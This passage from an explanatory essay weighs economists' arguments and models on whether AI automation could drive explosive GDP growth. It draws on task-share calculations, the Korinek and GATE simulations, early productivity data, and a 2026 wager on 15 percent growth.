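Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how strong the drag could be, assuming that customers insist on human labor for some fraction of tasks, machines supply everything else without limit, and all workers move into the human tasks. With a quarter of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of one third, output rises eightfold. Keeping the increase below threefold would require reserving half of the tasks. The table shows the average yearly growth from their formula at that elasticity if the transition takes 10, 20 or 40 years.

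| Share of tasks reserved for people | Output multiplied by | Growth over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 57% | 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 32 | 41% | 19% | 9% |
| 25% | 8 | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 11% | 5% | 3% |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5 to 10 percent realistic and think an elasticity of one third is too low. They conclude that a preference for human work is "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Their range may be too low. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational work, about 30 percent of the labor force, although machines could do many of the tasks in those jobs. The eightfold increase also depends on workers changing jobs. The abundance of machine-made goods accounts for only a doubling, and the other factor of four comes from quadrupling the number of people in human work. A laid-off accountant may not make a good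 nurse, and if no workers changed jobs, growth over the ten years would be 7 percent a year instead of 23.

Even so, the calculation shows that Ozimek's argument gives only limited support to skeptics of explosive growth. A preference for human work limits how far output can eventually rise, but output could still rise quickly until then if everything else is automated quickly. On the less favorable assumptions, the preference could keep growth under 30 percent, and it would bring growth back down once machines had taken over the rest.

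### Would mass displacement bring growth?

Ozimek has a fallback if people want less human work than he expects. He told Garcia that mass white-collar unemployment would come with rapid growth, which would pay for the remedies. The government could redistribute income, cut income taxes to zero, or pay a wage subsidy, which tops up what an employer pays. Ozimek and his colleague Ben Glasner already favor such a subsidy for low-paid work, and he imagines one that guarantees $40 an hour. A wage subsidy can only add to existing demand for labor, so it would still depend on people wanting some work done by humans.

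An economic model from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, can be used to test this idea. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of workers) and all others. In the model, AI takes over cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs elsewhere. The table shows the results for the start of 2030 in three scenarios. The paper gives no probabilities for these scenarios.

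| Scenario | GDP growth | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0% | – | 2.9% | 60% |
| Modest | 2.4% | +1.6% | 2.9% | 59% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | +8.3% | 4.5% | 56% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | +32.4% | 17.9% | 45% |

Growth and unemployment rise together across the three scenarios, as Ozimek would expect, and neither of the milder two has high unemployment with slow growth. But Korinek and colleagues built much of this pattern into their assumptions. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, they assume that AI is more capable and more widely used, but also that it replaces workers more often and that new jobs are harder to find. None of the scenarios combines mediocre AI with severe disruption.

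They describe something close to it in a footnote, where they combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and assume that firms find it hard to add capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers as a whole earn less, and keeping cognitive workers' income on its former path would take 84 percent of the GDP gain. They give no unemployment or growth rate for this case. Since GDP ends up almost as high as in the substantial scenario, growth is probably well above 2 percent, so Ozimek may still be right that displacement brings growth. His point about the money is weaker, since compensating the losers would use up most of the gain.

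In the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Overall unemployment of 11.9 percent would leave about 20 million people out of work. Paying each of them the full wage subsidy of $40 an hour for a year would cost about $1.6 trillion, or about 5 percent of today's GDP. It would cost far more if everyone who now earns less than $40 an hour could claim it too.

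The model leaves out two things that bear on Ozimek's case. The first is that people prefer some work to be done by people. Musicians, teachers, cashiers and travel agents all count as cognitive workers in the model, and AI can eventually do all of their work, which probably overstates displacement. The second is that unemployed people spend less, which causes further job losses. This is the most obvious way for mass unemployment and weak growth to occur together. Imas has argued elsewhere that AI could shrink the economy in this way if income went to owners of capital who already had all they wanted. He now thinks this is less likely because those owners would want services performed by people.

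Ozimek treats redistribution as a political problem, not an economic one, but a comment under his essay objected that Americans fight even the modest redistribution they have. Korinek and colleagues observe that after past shocks, such as Chinese import competition, compensation mostly did not come on its own. Garcia argued that the people losing their jobs this time would be professionals with political influence, and he expects them to demand that automation slow down. If they succeeded, much of the growth that Ozimek counts on to pay for his remedies would not happen.

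## AI as labor, physical capital and the evidence so far

Firms can use their profits to buy more trucks and computers, but not to produce more adult workers. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on AI removing this limit. If AI can do a worker's job, firms can invest part of this year's output in chips and robots, which add to next year's labor and so produce more output to invest. Ozimek's doubts about research ideas have little bearing on this argument, because AI can raise output by doing ordinary work.

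### A workforce that money can buy

In an economy with a fixed number of workers, doubling the machines raises output by about 23 percent if machines account for 30 percent of production. Doubling research raises productivity by about 25 percent in the long run, according to estimates by Bloom and his coauthors that already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling both raises output by 54 percent. Because output grows by less than the investment in machines and research, each round of investment produces less growth than the one before, and growth slows toward zero unless the population grows.

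Now count AI workers among the machines. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers make twice as much, and the better technology adds its 25 percent on top. Output is 2.5 times as large from twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns, and it means that growth speeds up until something runs out. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for this is

*β* + *r* > 1

where *β* is the percentage by which output rises when all machines, including AI workers, increase by 1 percent, and *r* is the long-run gain in productivity from 1 percent more research. With *r* at about 0.32, *β* only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would speed up even if doubling every machine and AI worker raised output by little more than 60 percent.

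Goldschlag and Ozimek's essay does bear on *r*. If a flood of ideas failed to raise productivity at all, *r* would be zero and growth would stop speeding up. It could still be very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out a model with no technological progress whatever, in which the economy simply keeps adding AI workers and equipment. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

*c* < $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

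Here *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They put *c* at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, an investment share of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, as some researchers think, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same model gives growth of about 6 percent. The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent. They expect the price of computing to halve roughly every two and a half years, and think robots could also get much cheaper.

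Another worry is that AI workers would add output without adding consumers, so each person would have to consume far more, which may be hard without new products. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times over with no new technology. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work, and that probabilities below 20 percent are unreasonably low.

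### What Epoch AI's model adds

GATE, the Epoch AI model whose default settings give 30 percent growth by 2035, quantifies the same loop. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, the compute used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many digital workers do them. In the third, these workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra, so the model allows for some delay in building things.

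Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho write for Epoch AI that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that reaching 30 percent growth requires automating some 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to limit output more. Their default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, but they report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

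Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to the model. In this version, AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. This version produced the 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation.

These results depend on enormous investment. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Five of the largest American technology companies had capital expenditures of a little over $400 billion that year, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Potlogea and Ho admit that they cannot fully explain the gap. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, or that investors may see something the model gets wrong. In either case, there is no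 reason to expect an economy that invests a small fraction of the simulated amount to follow the simulated path.

Potlogea and Ho call GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and offer the model as a source of qualitative lessons. It ranks physical tasks, such as fixing a pipe, and office tasks, such as filing a tax return, only by how much computation they take. It doesn't separately model robotics or the time firms take to adopt a technology. Those omissions favor fast growth, but GATE also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which many economists consider the main way AI could raise growth.

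### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas accept the theory behind these models, and say that even a souped-up version of the growth model they teach undergraduates can produce an explosion. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, since in their view it requires five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
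- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, so that the Baumol effect stays weak and no scarce physical input holds production back.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Moll and Imas deny that AI is like adding a million workers to the economy, and there are at least two differences. Unlike a million immigrants, AI systems can't do manual work unless someone builds them hands. Immigrants would also spend most of their wages, whereas the earnings of AI systems go to owners, who may spend less of them.

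The other conditions vary in strictness. Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress doesn't meet the fifth condition but still reaches 30 percent growth, provided AI workers are cheap. Cyberattacks would have to become steadily more destructive to keep growth down year after year, because a constant level of damage lowers output only once.

Requiring five conditions at once also makes fast growth look less likely than it may be. If each condition had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 percent. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the obstacles to explosive growth are probably correlated. AI good enough to automate research would probably also help with robots and cyberdefense, so the five conditions are more likely to hold together than this calculation suggests.

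The first two conditions are the hardest to meet by the early 2030s. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman. One source of delay is building the machines, power lines and factories AI would need to act on the physical world.

### How fast physical capital can grow

Other economists make the argument from physical capital, which Ozimek does not make in his essays or his interview with Garcia. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data center campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. He projects that US developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and will have begun work on more. This would take $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country devoted to its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Access to power,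 transmission lines and suitable sites has become as important to the expansion as better chips and models.

Even so, computing may not be the scarcest input. If an AI worker costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the $7.5 trillion cost of those 183 gigawatts would buy the equivalent of 500 million workers, three times the US labor force. At their less favorable estimate, it would buy 50 million. Both numbers are very rough, and much of the capacity will go to training new models. But if either is roughly right, these workers will be short of physical capital to work with.

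Erdil and Besiroglu value the US capital stock at about $70 trillion. Increasing it by 30 percent in a year would take $21 trillion, roughly two thirds of GDP, on top of replacing what wears out. Their model doesn't require this much investment because ordinary capital becomes far more productive when each factory and office has many more AI workers to run it. Every dollar of ordinary capital would have to yield about five dollars of output a year, up from less than 50 cents today, for the economy to grow 30 percent with 20 percent of output invested and 70 percent of that investment going to AI (the split that maximizes growth).

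The model allows such a jump because it sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital at 1. Elsewhere in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy. At 0.5, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, growth is about 11 percent instead of 30. That is still more than twice what Moll and Imas expect, so scarce capital weakens the case for 30 percent growth much more than the case for 10 percent.

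Past booms show how quickly countries have built. According to a forum comment, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent. They argue that explosive growth needs only twice that peak rate, with AI helping to build. But South Korea and China could copy factories and power plants that richer countries had already designed. An economy at the technological frontier would need new designs, although AI might produce them.

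The forum comment also argues that economic theory sets no limit on how productive new capital goods can be. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tries to find a practical limit using official tables of what each US industry buys from the others. It calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, without better technology, if it concentrated on the industries that matter most for reproducing its own equipment. This is a maximum for an economy whose machines already do all the work that people do now, and the calculation doesn't cover how long the world will take to reach that point.

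The fast-growth side also has doubts on that point. In early 2024 Erdil thought that AI able to automate all remote jobs was about 40 years away, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. The article's author added that even this would probably not cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs involve physical work. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, though Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029. He expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. If Erdil's median is right, Moll and Imas could be right about most of the 10 to 15 years they discuss but wrong about what follows.

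### AI adoption and productivity in 2026

So far AI has affected construction and prices more clearly than productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up headline inflation. AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

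Surveys of firms show that AI adoption is shallow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026) finds that executives think AI has made their firms more productive, but that the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This is somewhat at odds with the view of Goldschlag and Ozimek, who are more doubtful about gains from innovation and demand than about gains from cost cutting.

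Imas reads the national figures differently from the Federal Reserve's researchers. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were starting to show. In the first version of the essay, he had seen no sign of them in the aggregate statistics but expected that to change soon.

The evidence so far can't settle a forecast for the 2030s. If most firms barely use AI, we can learn little from national statistics about its effect on firms that use it heavily, and Carollo and colleagues themselves think most of the transition is still ahead. In theory, the largest gains also come late. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, with an elasticity of 0.5, output is proportional to 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply. Automating the first 10 percent of tasks raises output by 23 percent.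 Going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies it by four, because the same workers can concentrate on half as many tasks. If each step took ten years, growth would be about 2 percent a year in the first case and 15 percent in the second.

The model exaggerates the late surge because it assumes unlimited machines and workers who move freely between jobs. But it shows that an economy heading for explosive growth could look ordinary for years. The present figures are more useful as evidence against short timelines. For growth to reach 15 percent by 2033, AI adoption would have to spread and deepen within about seven years, and firms would have to buy the necessary equipment.

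### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 Moll and four other people bet on whether that will happen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level as of a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems. The bettors use Bureau of Economic Analysis data and adjust the stakes for inflation.

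| Bets on 15 percent growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these 4-to-1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent, since 0.20 × $4 equals 0.80 × $1. MacAskill, a philosopher, has reason to accept the bet if he thinks the chance is higher, and Moll has reason to accept if he thinks it is lower. The fast-growth side may want a chance well above 20 percent before betting, because it would collect its winnings in a much richer world, where an extra $100,000 might matter less. This is less of a concern for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

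The bet's threshold is at the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent. If income per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll would win the bet, but his and Imas's view that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely would have been badly wrong. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, the fast-growth side could lose the bet and still be right about AI's effect on growth.

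More people have since joined the bet. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the terms that the economist Arnold Kling described on 9 November. In Kling's account, Moll pays $80,000 if he loses and receives $20,000 if he wins, double his original stakes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side in that account, and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's. Neither the original document nor EconoTimes names Ozimek as a party.
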